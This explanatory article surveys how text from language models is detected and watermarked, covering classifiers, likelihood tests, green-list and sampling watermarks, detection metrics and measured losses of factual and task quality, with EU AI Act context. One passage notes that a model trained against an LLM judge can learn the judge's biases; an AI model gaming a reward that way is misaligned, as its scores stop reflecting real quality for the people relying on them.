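# Detectability and task quality in language model text, and how reinforcement learning can balance them

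## What makes a model's text detectable, and how are detectability and quality measured?

Detectability is how reliably a program can tell a language model's text from text that a person wrote. Task quality is how well the text does its job, such as answering a question, summarising news stories or earning a good mark as an essay. A provider, the company that builds a model and offers it to users, would like both. The usual way of making text recognisable interferes with the model's choice of words, which may make the text worse. Since about 2023, researchers have measured this loss of quality for watermarks, which are statistical signals that a provider deliberately puts into text. Some have instead used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to write text that a detector recognises and that scores well at its task.

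### From probabilities to words

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and all the text so far. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens:

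π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where π stands for the model. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a public explanation from the company behind the Claude models, illustrates one step with an unfinished sentence about cold weather. "Sugary" has almost no chance of coming next. "Overcast" and "grey" both have a good chance, and a random number settles which of them appears. Systems commonly trim the list before drawing: Xu, Yao and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens and called this the standard setting.

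Detection can use either part of this process, the probabilities or the random number. The probabilities differ from any human writer's habits, so the text leans towards certain words and constructions. A provider can also replace the random number with one computed from a secret key, and later check whether a text is consistent with that key.

### Leftover traces and deliberate marks

A trained classifier is the most common tool for finding traces already present in a text. Developers train a neural network on labeled human and machine texts to output the probability that a new text came from a machine. The standard example is OpenAI's 2019 detector, which researchers still use as a benchmark. It is built on RoBERTa, a text-reading network from the same year. Later classifiers vary the training data. According to *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (Saito,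 Koike and colleagues, 2026), MAGE was trained on text from many generators in many domains, and RADAR was trained against a paraphrasing model designed to evade it.

Likelihood-based tests need no labelled examples. They use a language model to calculate how probable the text is. DetectGPT relies on the observation that machine text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so small rewrites make it less probable, while small rewrites of human text show no such pattern. Fast-DetectGPT replaces the rewrites with a faster calculation. Binoculars uses two related models. It measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides that by how improbable one model's predictions for the same text are under the other. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Dividing corrects for unusual prompts, which lead to unusual text that a test based only on improbability would misclassify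 as human.

Commercial detection services also work without any key. Anthropic describes them as looking for tell-tale phrasing, such as a fondness for the word "quietly".

A watermark adds detectable evidence to text as the model generates it. In a green-list watermark, the provider uses a key to select favoured tokens at each step and raises their scores, so they appear more often than expected by chance. Claude's watermark, a version of the SynthID-Text method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, instead works through the random number used in sampling. The key and the few preceding words determine which candidate the sampling routine picks. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can check the record of the game afterwards.

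This kind of watermark works only where the model has more than one good continuation to choose from. There is just one after "2 + 2 =", and the same is true in much of computer code and in the title of Newton's *Principia*. If a person wrote a text and Claude just proofread it, the text may contain too few of Claude's choices for the watermark to be detected. Because each provider holds its own key, a test for Claude's watermark can't show whether another model wrote the text.

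*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary European code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the law. It calls for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, though Bontcheva and colleagues concede that the watermark may be less reliable there than in very long text. They judged detection without marks not mature enough to meet the legal standard and left it optional.

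Training the model for a particular detector falls between these. Xu and colleagues adjust the model's weights so that a paired detector can recognise its output. The signal is deliberate, as with a watermark, but sampling does not depend on a key, and the detector is a language model.

### Why a provider wants the signal and fears it

Saito and colleagues argue that a provider has commercial reasons to want its model's text to be both detectable and good. A provider that can recognise its own model's text can track how people use the model after release, including for academic fraud, spam and disinformation. But users who notice a loss of quality can move to a competitor whose text is harder to detect, so a provider that marks its text heavily and loses its users gains very little traceability.

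Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported the end of this grace period and a penalty of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

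Some users objected at once. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so any scheme that shifts the choice between them must sometimes deliver the worse word. Gruber accepts compromises for speed and cost, because those serve the user, and refuses any for the sake of a hidden mark. Anthropic replies that the watermark has no practical effect on quality. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, relays a report by the news site Euractiv in which Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code, says that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set the 200-token threshold, roughly 150 words, with that in mind. (Bontcheva is of course defending a rule that she helped to write.)

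The disagreement depends partly on which watermark is meant. Gruber describes a green-list scheme, and his objection has force there because the provider makes some words more likely than the model would have. According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark leaves the probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the random number used in sampling. If so, the choice between "overcast" and "grey" would have been random anyway, and Gruber's complaint applies equally to ordinary sampling without a watermark. Measurements are needed to determine whether a particular watermark leaves the probabilities unchanged, and whether anyone would notice if it didn't.

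### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each text a score and classifies it as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-written texts that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance in a single number without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some papers multiply it by 100. AUROC is convenient, but it can be badly misleading.

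A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no machine text at a low FPR. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 human essays and 1,000 machine essays. It gives 50 of the human essays, perhaps the most formal ones, higher scores than any machine essay, and it scores the other 950 below every machine essay. Each machine essay then scores higher than 950 of the 1,000 human ones, so AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. If a university insists on an FPR of at most 1%, the detector may flag no more than 10 of the human essays. The threshold must then be above every machine essay, so the TPR is zero. To catch even one machine essay, the university would have to lower the threshold until it falsely accused 50 human writers, an FPR of 5%.

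Real detectors come close to this. Saito and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answer questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations with answers written by people. They tested several watermarks at the default settings of an open-source toolkit, each with its own detector, and also ran the 2019 OpenAI detector on the model's unmarked answers. Four of the results, in percent:

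| Text | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green-list watermark (KGW) | 99.6 | 89.8 | 75.8 |
| Sampling watermark (EXP-Gumbel) | 98.7 | 76.3 | 54.3 |
| No watermark, OpenAI detector | 97.1 | 82.5 | 65.0 |
| Sampling watermark (SynthID) | 93.5 | 17.3 | 0.0 |

SynthID's AUROC of 93.5 would be considered good in many papers, but at a 1% false positive rate its detector caught only about one answer in six. The ranking of the methods also depends on the metric. EXP-Gumbel scores higher than the unmarked text on AUROC but lower at both strict thresholds.

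The last column needs some caution because it depends on a single human answer. The test used 200 questions with three human answers each, or 600 human texts, and 0.1% of 600 is less than one text, so the threshold has to be above the highest-scoring human answer. SynthID's zero means that this answer scored at least as high as every watermarked one. That result reflects chance as well as poor detection, and a larger human sample might give a higher figure.

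Xu and colleagues instead fix the TPR and report how many human texts the detector flags. On text from OPT-1.3B, a small older model, a sampling watermark called EXP had an AUROC of 0.9777. At a threshold that caught 90% of the marked texts, its detector flagged no human texts, but at a threshold that caught 99%, it flagged all of them. The watermark probably failed to register in a few percent of the machine texts, so any threshold low enough to catch those texts also flagged every human text. The university example had the opposite fault, with a few human texts scoring too high. A provider that cares mainly about avoiding false accusations could accept EXP's fault, but AUROC doesn't distinguish between the two faults.

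A 1% false-positive rate (FPR) may still be too high. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's new text watermark can be detected in about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target. At those rates, a teacher who checks 1,000 short human essays and 20 watermarked ones can expect 16 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so more than a third of the accusations would fall on students who wrote their own essays. The share of false accusations grows as machine text becomes rarer, which is why people who work on high-stakes uses ask for an FPR of 0.1% or less.

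Text without a watermark also seems to become harder to detect as models improve. When Saito and colleagues ran the OpenAI detector on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, its average AUROC over three tasks fell from 88.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 81.2 at 8 billion and 76.0 at 14 billion. This result covers only one model family and one old classifier. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored 99 or above on the same team's unwatermarked Llama-3 text, so the choice of detector matters at least as much as the size of the model.

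### Scoring the text

No single number captures whether a text is good, and the four common measures fail in different ways.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under some scoring model. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens) )

and a perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Lower counts as better. Perplexity is cheap and needs no reference answer, and it does catch garbled text. But what it rewards is predictability. A paragraph that repeats one sentence over and over has very low perplexity, and so has a fluent falsehood, while an exact but unusual word makes the figure worse. It also shifts with the sampling settings. Xu and colleagues measured noticeably worse log-perplexity for two watermarks that their designers meant to be free of distortion, about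 3.1 against 2.5 for a green-list watermark, and suspected that the cause was the sampling. Those two watermarks could not use the same 50-token trimming as the rest. Some of what looks like the cost of a watermark may therefore be the cost of drawing from a longer list of tokens. There is a further awkwardness, in that several detectors treat high probability as evidence of a machine. A model that improves its perplexity may make itself easier to detect for no other reason.

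ROUGE-L compares the text with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The score combines the share of the reference and the share of the new text that this sequence makes up. Suppose the reference is "Bats are not blind". The false answer "Bats are blind" shares three words in order, which is all of its own words and three quarters of the reference, so it scores about 86 out of 100. The correct answer "These animals can see perfectly well" shares no words and scores 0. Leaving out "not" lowers the score no more than leaving out "very" would. Long answers score low whatever the method, since there are many good ways to answer a question. In the experiments of Saito and colleagues, the unmodified Llama-3 model scored 22.9 on ELI5 and 26.5 on news summaries, and the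 differences at issue between methods are about one to three points.

A second language model can act as a judge, grading a response when given the task and a marking scheme. Because it takes meaning into account, it can recognise a good paraphrase that ROUGE-L would score at zero. Saito and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to mark essays on the 0 to 9 scale of the IELTS English examination, where the unmodified Llama-3 averaged 6.77. But judges tend to favour longer and more confident answers, and text that resembles their own, and they can miss factual errors that they would also make. These biases matter more when a model is trained to raise the judge's marks, because it can learn them along with the qualities the marking scheme was meant to measure.

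The choice of measure can determine whether a loss in quality is detected. With the EXP-Gumbel watermark, Llama-3's ROUGE-L on ELI5 fell from 22.9 to 22.6 and its score on news summaries stayed at 26.5, while the judge's score for essays fell from 6.77 to 4.81. These are different tasks, so the judge may have been scoring worse text. It is also quite possible that word overlap didn't capture damage that a reader would have noticed.

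Human ratings come closest to measuring what a provider cares about, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Anthropic relies on them in its case for SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind used a watermarked model for part of the traffic to its chatbot, Gemini, and found no statistically significant difference in the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These results are decent evidence against a large loss, but they can't exclude a small one. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are self-selected and react to the whole answer, and few raters check facts or pause over one slightly wrong synonym. A loss confined to unusual prompts would also barely change the average. Gruber's complaint is about individual words, a difference that such a test could barely detect.

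### Rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses scores like these to change the model itself. In its vocabulary the model is a policy: the situation it faces is the text so far, and its action is the next token. The training program has the policy write responses, gives each response a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights so that responses with high rewards become more probable. (PPO and GRPO are two algorithms for this, and DPO gets a similar effect from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.) The reward can come from any source that yields a number, including a judge's mark or a detector's score. A policy that chases a number without restraint may drift into strange text that scores well and reads badly, so the program usually subtracts a KL penalty (the letters stand for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another).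 In the form that Xu and colleagues use, the quantity to maximise is, in essence,

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

averaged over responses y that the policy writes, where r is the reward, π₀ is the base model as it stood before training, and β sets the price of moving away from it. They set β to 0.1. If the trained model gives every response the same probability as before, the penalty is zero, and it grows as the two distributions separate. The penalty measures distance from the base model and takes no account of quality. A model can pay a large penalty for becoming much better at its task, or a small one for working the same irritating phrase into every answer.

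## How much quality does a watermark cost?

A green-list watermark changes the model's probabilities directly, so it is easy to trace how it lowers quality. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and designers of new watermarks still use it as a baseline they try to outperform.

### The green list, step by step

Before the model picks each token, the program uses a fixed rule (a hash function) to turn the previous token into a number, which seeds a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens (typically a half or a quarter), and a red list, which holds the rest. In the private version of the scheme, the hash also takes a secret key as input. Anyone with the rule and the key can later rebuild every split from the text without running the model.

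Kirchenbauer and colleagues first describe a hard version, in which the program never picks a red token. With γ at a half, a writer who doesn't know the lists picks a red token about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 tokens without a red one is about 1 in 65,000. This makes detection very easy, but the text is sometimes terrible. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but with half of all keys "Obama" is red in that position, so the model can't write the name.

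The soft version gives green tokens a bonus instead. A language model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The program adds δ to the score of every green token before this conversion, which multiplies each green token's weight by e^δ. If the green tokens together held probability p, they now hold

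p′ = p × e^δ / (1 − p + p × e^δ)

The relative probabilities within each list stay as they were.

To detect the watermark, a program rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens G among the T tokens of the text, and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what is expected in unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. In 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of about 128 gives z = 4. If token colours behave like coin tosses, unmarked text reaches that score about 3 times in 100,000. With δ = 2, the marked texts in the original experiments averaged 159.5 green tokens.

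Token colours are less independent than coin tosses because language repeats itself. An article that names Barack Obama 20 times gets 20 green tokens, or 20 red ones, from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair of tokens only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test's actual false positive rate was consistently above the theoretical one. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tried 50 keys for each method on unmarked text and kept the key whose results came closest to the theory. Excess false positives matter for quality as well as for fairness to human writers, because a provider that has to set a stricter threshold also needs a stronger watermark.

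### When only one word fits

Suppose that the green tokens hold half of the probability, as they might after "The sky was", where many words would do. Now compare a position that needs one particular word, say the year in a date. The model gives this word a probability of 0.99, the word happens to be red, and the remaining 1% lies on green tokens. The formula gives the chance of a green token in each position:

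| δ | Many words fit | One word fits, and it is red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no watermark) | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

The soft version is appealing because a bonus of δ = 2 raises the green share by 38 points where the choice is free, but by only 6 points where it is not. At δ = 5 the green share in the free position has almost no room left to rise, while the model writes the wrong year three times out of five.

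Even the 7% adds up over a passage. If a paragraph contains ten such words, all red, an unmarked model gets every one right about 90% of the time. This falls to 49% at δ = 2 and to about 0.01% at δ = 5.

Raising δ this far improves detection only slightly, at least in ordinary prose. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B continue news articles for 200 tokens, the test at z = 4 detected 76.7% of the watermarked texts at δ = 1, 98.4% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5. The texts it missed at δ = 2 typically left the model little choice of words, such as a sports report full of dates and times or an interview that the model reproduced almost word for word from its training data. A provider that wants to catch these too has to use a higher δ, which does the most damage to this kind of text.

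*Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of that damage from a strong soft watermark. One unmarked sentence calls a loss of genetic heritage "much more problematic", while its marked counterpart calls it "rather even more interesting" and has a z-score of 11.3. Another unmarked sentence begins with a court blocking a ruling on police searches, but its marked counterpart goes off topic to "finalizing two plans for your departure" and has a z-score of 26.6. The marked court sentence is visibly broken, but the change in meaning in the heritage sentence is harder for a reader or a perplexity score to catch because the sentence is still fluent.

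In the original paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a guarantee about quality, an upper bound on the expected perplexity of the next token under the watermark, measured on a log scale. But with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the bound is about 4.2 times the unmarked value, which is too loose to show whether a reader would notice a difference.

### The least damage for a given signal

Two analyses derive the least damage a green-list watermark must do to produce a given amount of signal, but they lead to opposite designs because they use different measures of damage.

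Wouters (2024), in *Optimizing Watermarks for Large Language Models*, measures it as the rise in log-perplexity, the average of −log p per token under the unmarked model. The analysis covers every watermark that multiplies all green probabilities at a position by one factor and all red ones by another. If the watermark raises the green share at some position by s, the expected cost there is s × B, where

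B = (average −log p of a green draw) − (average −log p of a red draw)

B is how much more surprising a typical green token is than a typical red one. When two words are equally likely and one is green, B is 0 and the signal does not reduce quality. In the year example, if a single green token has the remaining 1% probability, its −log p is 4.6 and the right word's is 0.01, so B is about 4.6.

Because the quality loss is proportional to s, marking a position at partial strength has no advantage. The plan that loses the least quality for a given amount of signal is to force a green token wherever B is below some cutoff and leave the model alone elsewhere. Moving the cutoff traces out a Pareto frontier, the set of options where more signal is impossible without losing more quality. The proof assumes that marking earlier words doesn't change what kind of positions come up later. For the result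 to cover the detection rate as well as the expected number of green tokens, the lists must also be fair on average, and the colours of different tokens must be independent with equal chances of green.

Wouters checked the independence assumption and found that it fails, more so for stronger watermarks, because some texts allow more freedom of wording than others. The failure seemed to matter little in the main experiment, where OPT-1.3B continued news articles for 30 tokens. The optimal watermark reached the predicted frontier and beat the ordinary green list.

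The choice of measure mattered more. Wouters also tested news summaries and English-to-Romanian translations, scored with ROUGE-1, the overlap of single words with a reference. On that measure, the ordinary green list did better than the "optimal" one. A likely reason is that B can be negative. When the green tokens happen to be the predictable ones, forcing green lowers perplexity, so the optimal watermark scores better on perplexity by making the text more predictable. It also reduced the variety of word pairs and triples more than the ordinary green list did.

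In *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to perplexity for much the same reason. A model that always picks the most likely word has excellent perplexity but is badly distorted. They measure damage by the KL divergence between the marked and unmarked models, which also appears in the KL penalty. They minimise the average divergence per token while requiring the green share to rise by at least a target amount on average.

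Under KL divergence, the optimum is the same δ at every position. When the bonus at a position is δ, raising the green share there by a small amount increases the divergence by δ times that amount. If one position had a higher δ than another, shifting a little of the green surplus to the position with the lower δ would therefore reduce the total divergence. The best watermark under KL divergence is thus gentle and even, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had designed it, whereas the best under log-perplexity is all or nothing.

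The right value of δ still depends on the model, the prompt and the text. Cai and colleagues contrast "Where is the capital of U.K.?" with a question about someone's favourite colour, which leaves far more room for a signal. With a fixed δ, detectability and loss of quality therefore vary across prompts. Their algorithm adjusts δ as the model writes, raising δ when the gain in the green share is below the target and lowering δ when the gain is above it. They proved that the result approaches the optimum as the text gets longer, provided that the unmarked green shares at different positions are independent draws from one distribution and that the best δ lies within a known range. The guarantee weakens as systematic differences between positions grow.

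In tests with Llama-3-8B on web text, the adaptive method had only a tiny advantage over a well-chosen fixed δ. At a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000, it caught 99% of marked texts at a KL divergence of 0.34 per token, and a green list with δ = 5 and γ = 0.7 caught 99% at 0.35. Keeping δ = 5 but lowering γ to 0.5 raised the divergence to 0.65, while δ = 1 reduced it to 0.05 but caught only 27% of marked texts. The main benefit of the adaptive method is that it avoids a new search for good settings for each model.

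Cai and colleagues also proved a limit for every possible watermark and detector. Let D be the KL divergence over a whole text between the unmarked model and the model running with one particular key. Then

FPR + share of marked texts missed ≥ 1 − √(1 − e^(−D))

where the FPR concerns unmarked text from the same model. If D is 0, the two error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing. To bring the sum down to 2%, D must be at least 3.2. Over 200 tokens that is 0.016 per token, and over a 20-token answer it is ten times as much, so short answers are the hard case even for a perfect design.

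### Putting the signal in the random numbers

Anthropic claims that Claude's watermark marks text without changing the model's probabilities. That claim is compatible with this limit, though the two seem to conflict, because "unchanged" refers to the probabilities averaged over keys.

Gumbel-max sampling, which Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner presented in 2022, is the simplest case. From the key and the last few tokens, the program computes a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest value of

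r^(1/p)

where p is the token's ordinary probability. The exponent handicaps unlikely tokens. A token with p = 0.01 and a good draw of r = 0.9 ends up with 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003. If the numbers r are as good as random, each token wins with exactly its own probability p. Somebody who asks one question receives an ordinary sample from the model, and so in theory loses nothing.

The detector recomputes r for each token in the text. In unmarked text, r averages 0.5. In marked text, a token that had probability p when the program picked it has an r that averages 1/(1 + p). For a free choice at p = 0.5, this average is 0.67, well above 0.5. For a forced word at p = 0.99, it is 0.503, which is almost no evidence of a watermark. Detection therefore depends on the text's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens. A green list with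 a high δ gets signal from forced words by replacing some of them with other tokens, while Gumbel-max leaves them intact and gets almost no signal from them.

SynthID-Text reaches a similar result through a knockout tournament. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, describe the steps. The program draws a large number of candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, with repeats. In each round the key assigns every token a 0 or a 1, the candidates meet in pairs, the 1 beats the 0, and ties go to chance. The last candidate left becomes the next token. Thirty rounds would need about a billion candidates, so in practice the program gets the same effect by rescaling the probabilities once per round:

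new probability = old probability × (1 + g − μ)

where g is the token's 0 or 1 and μ is the total probability of the tokens that have a 1. If two words have probability 0.5 each and only one of them has a 1, a single round makes them 0.75 and 0.25. Under another key it is the other way round, and over all keys the average is still 0.5. For the forced word at 0.99, the worst that a round can do is to raise the wrong word from 1% to 2%. The detector averages the 0s and 1s of the tokens in the text and looks for an excess of 1s. SynthID-Text also has a stronger mode with more than two competitors in each match, which gives up the guarantee.

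These schemes distort the model a great deal under any single key. Cai and colleagues show that Gumbel-max has zero distance from the original model when averaged over keys, but that the average distance under one fixed key equals the model's entire entropy, because the key determines every token. That satisfies their limit, but it can cause problems in practice because a provider typically reuses one key, so the same few preceding tokens always lead to the same pseudorandom numbers. Fernandez and colleagues note that identical prompts produce identical answers under Gumbel-max. Cai and colleagues also cite Kuditipudi and colleagues' observation that the marked model can get stuck repeating one sentence, since each repetition recreates the context that led to it. A common safeguard is to switch the watermark off whenever the recent context has already occurred, though those positions then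 provide no evidence of the watermark.

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) ask for a much stronger property. Without the key, no feasible computation should be able to tell marked output from unmarked output, however many prompts a user tries. If that holds, no user can notice a loss of quality, because noticing it would distinguish the two. The ordinary guarantee for SynthID-Text is narrower. Park and colleagues point out that it covers the choice of a single token under a random key, not whole passages written under a fixed key.

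### Measured costs

Early evaluations relied mainly on perplexity and found little harm, but benchmarks with real tasks found more. *WaterBench* (2023) made comparisons fairer by setting every watermark to the same detection strength before measuring quality, since any watermark looks harmless if it is weak enough. It used tasks of different lengths and GPT-4 as a judge. In *WaterSearch* (2025), Lin, Shao and colleagues credit Ajith and co-workers with finding that watermarks hurt performance when the output is short.

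The loss in quality varies widely with the task, and so does which watermark scores higher. Lin and colleagues used WaterBench with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and tuned each watermark so that its detector caught about 95% of marked texts. On Copen, a task with short answers, the hard green list scored 4.5 and the soft one 41.0. On open-ended instructions the order reversed, and the hard list scored 13.3 and the soft one 6.4.

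Lin and colleagues then generated each stretch of text five times, once without a watermark and four times with different random seeds, and kept the version that best combined similarity to the unmarked text with a high green count. The hard list's score on open-ended instructions rose from 13.3 to 27.7, with no loss of detection. Much of the damage seems to come from unlucky splits of the vocabulary, which a provider can avoid by generating more candidates, though this takes more computation.

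*BiMark* (2025) compared watermarked with unmarked output at moderate strengths (δ = 1, 1.5 and 2) on news summaries and machine translation. All four of its scores fell at every step. The losses were between 0.3 and 0.6 points at δ = 1 and between 1.3 and 2.3 points at δ = 2, the largest from 21.93 to 19.63, or about a tenth. The loss at δ = 2 is noticeable, although Kirchenbauer and colleagues had found the effect of that setting nearly invisible in news prose.

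Facts suffer more than these averages suggest. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, gave models a Wikipedia passage and asked for facts that it contains, such as a date, a quantity or a name. They ran 1,000 questions with and without each watermark and counted how many answers went from right to wrong, minus those that went from wrong to right. They also tuned each watermark to three detection rates at an FPR of 1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the net loss of accuracy in percentage points was:

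| Watermark | TPR 50% | TPR 90% | TPR 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list (KGW) | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| Green list that skips confident choices (SWEET) | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

At the same detection rate, the green list loses three to five times as many facts as the sampling schemes. The Gumbel-max row is the least certain, because Gumbel-max has no strength setting of its own and Ye and colleagues don't explain how they brought it to each detection rate. Results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were very similar.

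SWEET's row is surprising because the method applies the bonus only where the model is unsure, which should protect the forced words. But a model can be unsure about a word that the passage determines. It may hesitate between 12 May and 21 May even though the passage gives the date, and SWEET then marks the date like any other word. When Ye and colleagues instead exempted every token that carries a fact in the supplied passage, and retuned the watermark to the same 90% detection, the green list's loss fell from 12.9 points to 2.4. Making the model attend more to the passage brought it down to 0.9. So most of the errors came from marking the fact itself, and the rest from earlier marked words that had led the answer away from its source. The second kind grew with length and accounted for most errors after about 70 tokens. This approach is promising for answers based on a document, but it has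 no obvious counterpart when the facts exist only in the model's memory.

The losses from the sampling schemes are harder to reconcile with the theory. A scheme that preserves the model's distribution on average should turn right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse. For one such method, Unbiased Watermark, Ye and colleagues found that 7.1% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero by a wide margin. They attribute the errors to individual runs straying from the narrow range of outputs that exact facts require. But this can happen with any random sampling, and it explains changes in both directions, not the imbalance. The imbalance presumably comes from something the guarantee doesn't cover, such as using one key for all the questions, or some interaction with the other sampling settings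 (the tests also penalised repeated words). Until someone separates these causes, the loss of 3 or 4 points is better attributed to these implementations than to the principle behind them.

Google DeepMind's live trial in Gemini, which Dathathri, See and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, found no significant difference in users' ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked answers, which suggests a smaller loss. The two results are compatible because the trial averaged over everyday traffic, where many answers contain no exact figure to get wrong, and Google did not have to tune the watermark to catch 90% of short factual answers. At a detection rate of 50%, the SynthID-style scheme lost only half a point even in the factual test. Users would also miss many errors of this kind. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the passage names the case *Doe v. Smith* and the watermarked answer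 cites *Doe v. Smithson*.

### Why the estimates disagree

The effect of a given δ depends on the model, though many studies report δ as if it were a common unit of strength. *Watermarkability* (2026) applied the same very strong bonus, δ = 20, to two models answering the same 256 questions. Under one rule for choosing the favoured tokens, perplexity fell slightly for OPT-125M, a very small and old model, but rose to about 3.6 times its unmarked value for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had the larger increase under every rule tested. A newer model is probably more certain of its next word, so the same bonus overrides stronger preferences. A finding that δ = 2 is harmless in tests with OPT may therefore not carry over to current models.

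Matching the detection rate, as WaterBench proposed, removes this problem but makes the results depend more on the task. In the factual test of Ye and colleagues, the unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, so the model was effectively choosing among fewer than two tokens at each step. Reaching 90% detection in such text required a strong bias toward green-list tokens, which raised perplexity to 12.98. News continuations offer much more choice, and δ = 2 was enough for 98% detection. The two studies appear to disagree about how much harm the same watermark does because they applied it at very different strengths.

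The results for Gumbel-max conflict the most. It did well in the factual test, and Fernandez and colleagues, who had a model rephrase passages from Dickens with a watermark, found that it offered the best balance of quality and detection under ordinary sampling. But in the experiments of Saito and colleagues, it sharply lowered the judge's marks for essays. Park and colleagues also got poor results with it when they tested small models on encyclopedia and news text in six languages. Gumbel-max shifted the median perplexity by 1.31 on average, about as much as the green list (1.29) and more than SynthID-Text (0.46). Its effect on how much the outputs overlap with one another was about 11 times that of the green list.

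Repetition could explain most of this. A model that writes an essay or continues an article freely can fall into a loop or reuse the same phrases across texts, and a judge will mark that down. A model that rephrases 200 tokens of Dickens has less opportunity to loop because it follows the original. Park and colleagues report the size of each perplexity shift but not its direction, so their figure doesn't show whether the text became too predictable or garbled. Neither study directly tests whether repetition is the cause.

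The decoding method also affects text quality. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and selects the one with the highest overall probability. With eight beams, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a strong green list barely raised perplexity. Fernandez and colleagues found that beam search improved every method that can use it (Gumbel-max can't). Perplexity may overstate the benefit, though, because it measures how probable the text is, and beam search selects for probable text.

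Automatic scores can also miss changes that a reader would mind. In one rephrasing by Fernandez and colleagues, Scrooge's joke that the ghost has "more of gravy than of grave" about him becomes a remark about gristle and flesh. The pun is lost, but the similarity score is still 0.904. The loss may come from the rephrasing rather than the watermark, but the score fails to reflect it either way.

Code gives the clearest measurements, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Fernandez and colleagues had Llama models rewrite short Python functions with the Gumbel-max watermark. They raised the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, so that the watermark could influence more token choices. They set the false positive rate at 0.1% and counted detections only among the functions that still worked. At the normal temperature of 1.0, the 8-billion-parameter model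 produced working code 92% of the time, and 3% of that code was detected. At a temperature of 1.4, working code fell to 71% and detection rose to 29%. The 70-billion-parameter model still produced working code 90% of the time at 1.4, but none of it was detected, because the model's probabilities were so concentrated on single tokens that the watermark key had almost no effect on the output. No watermark in the comparison achieved high rates of both working code and detection.

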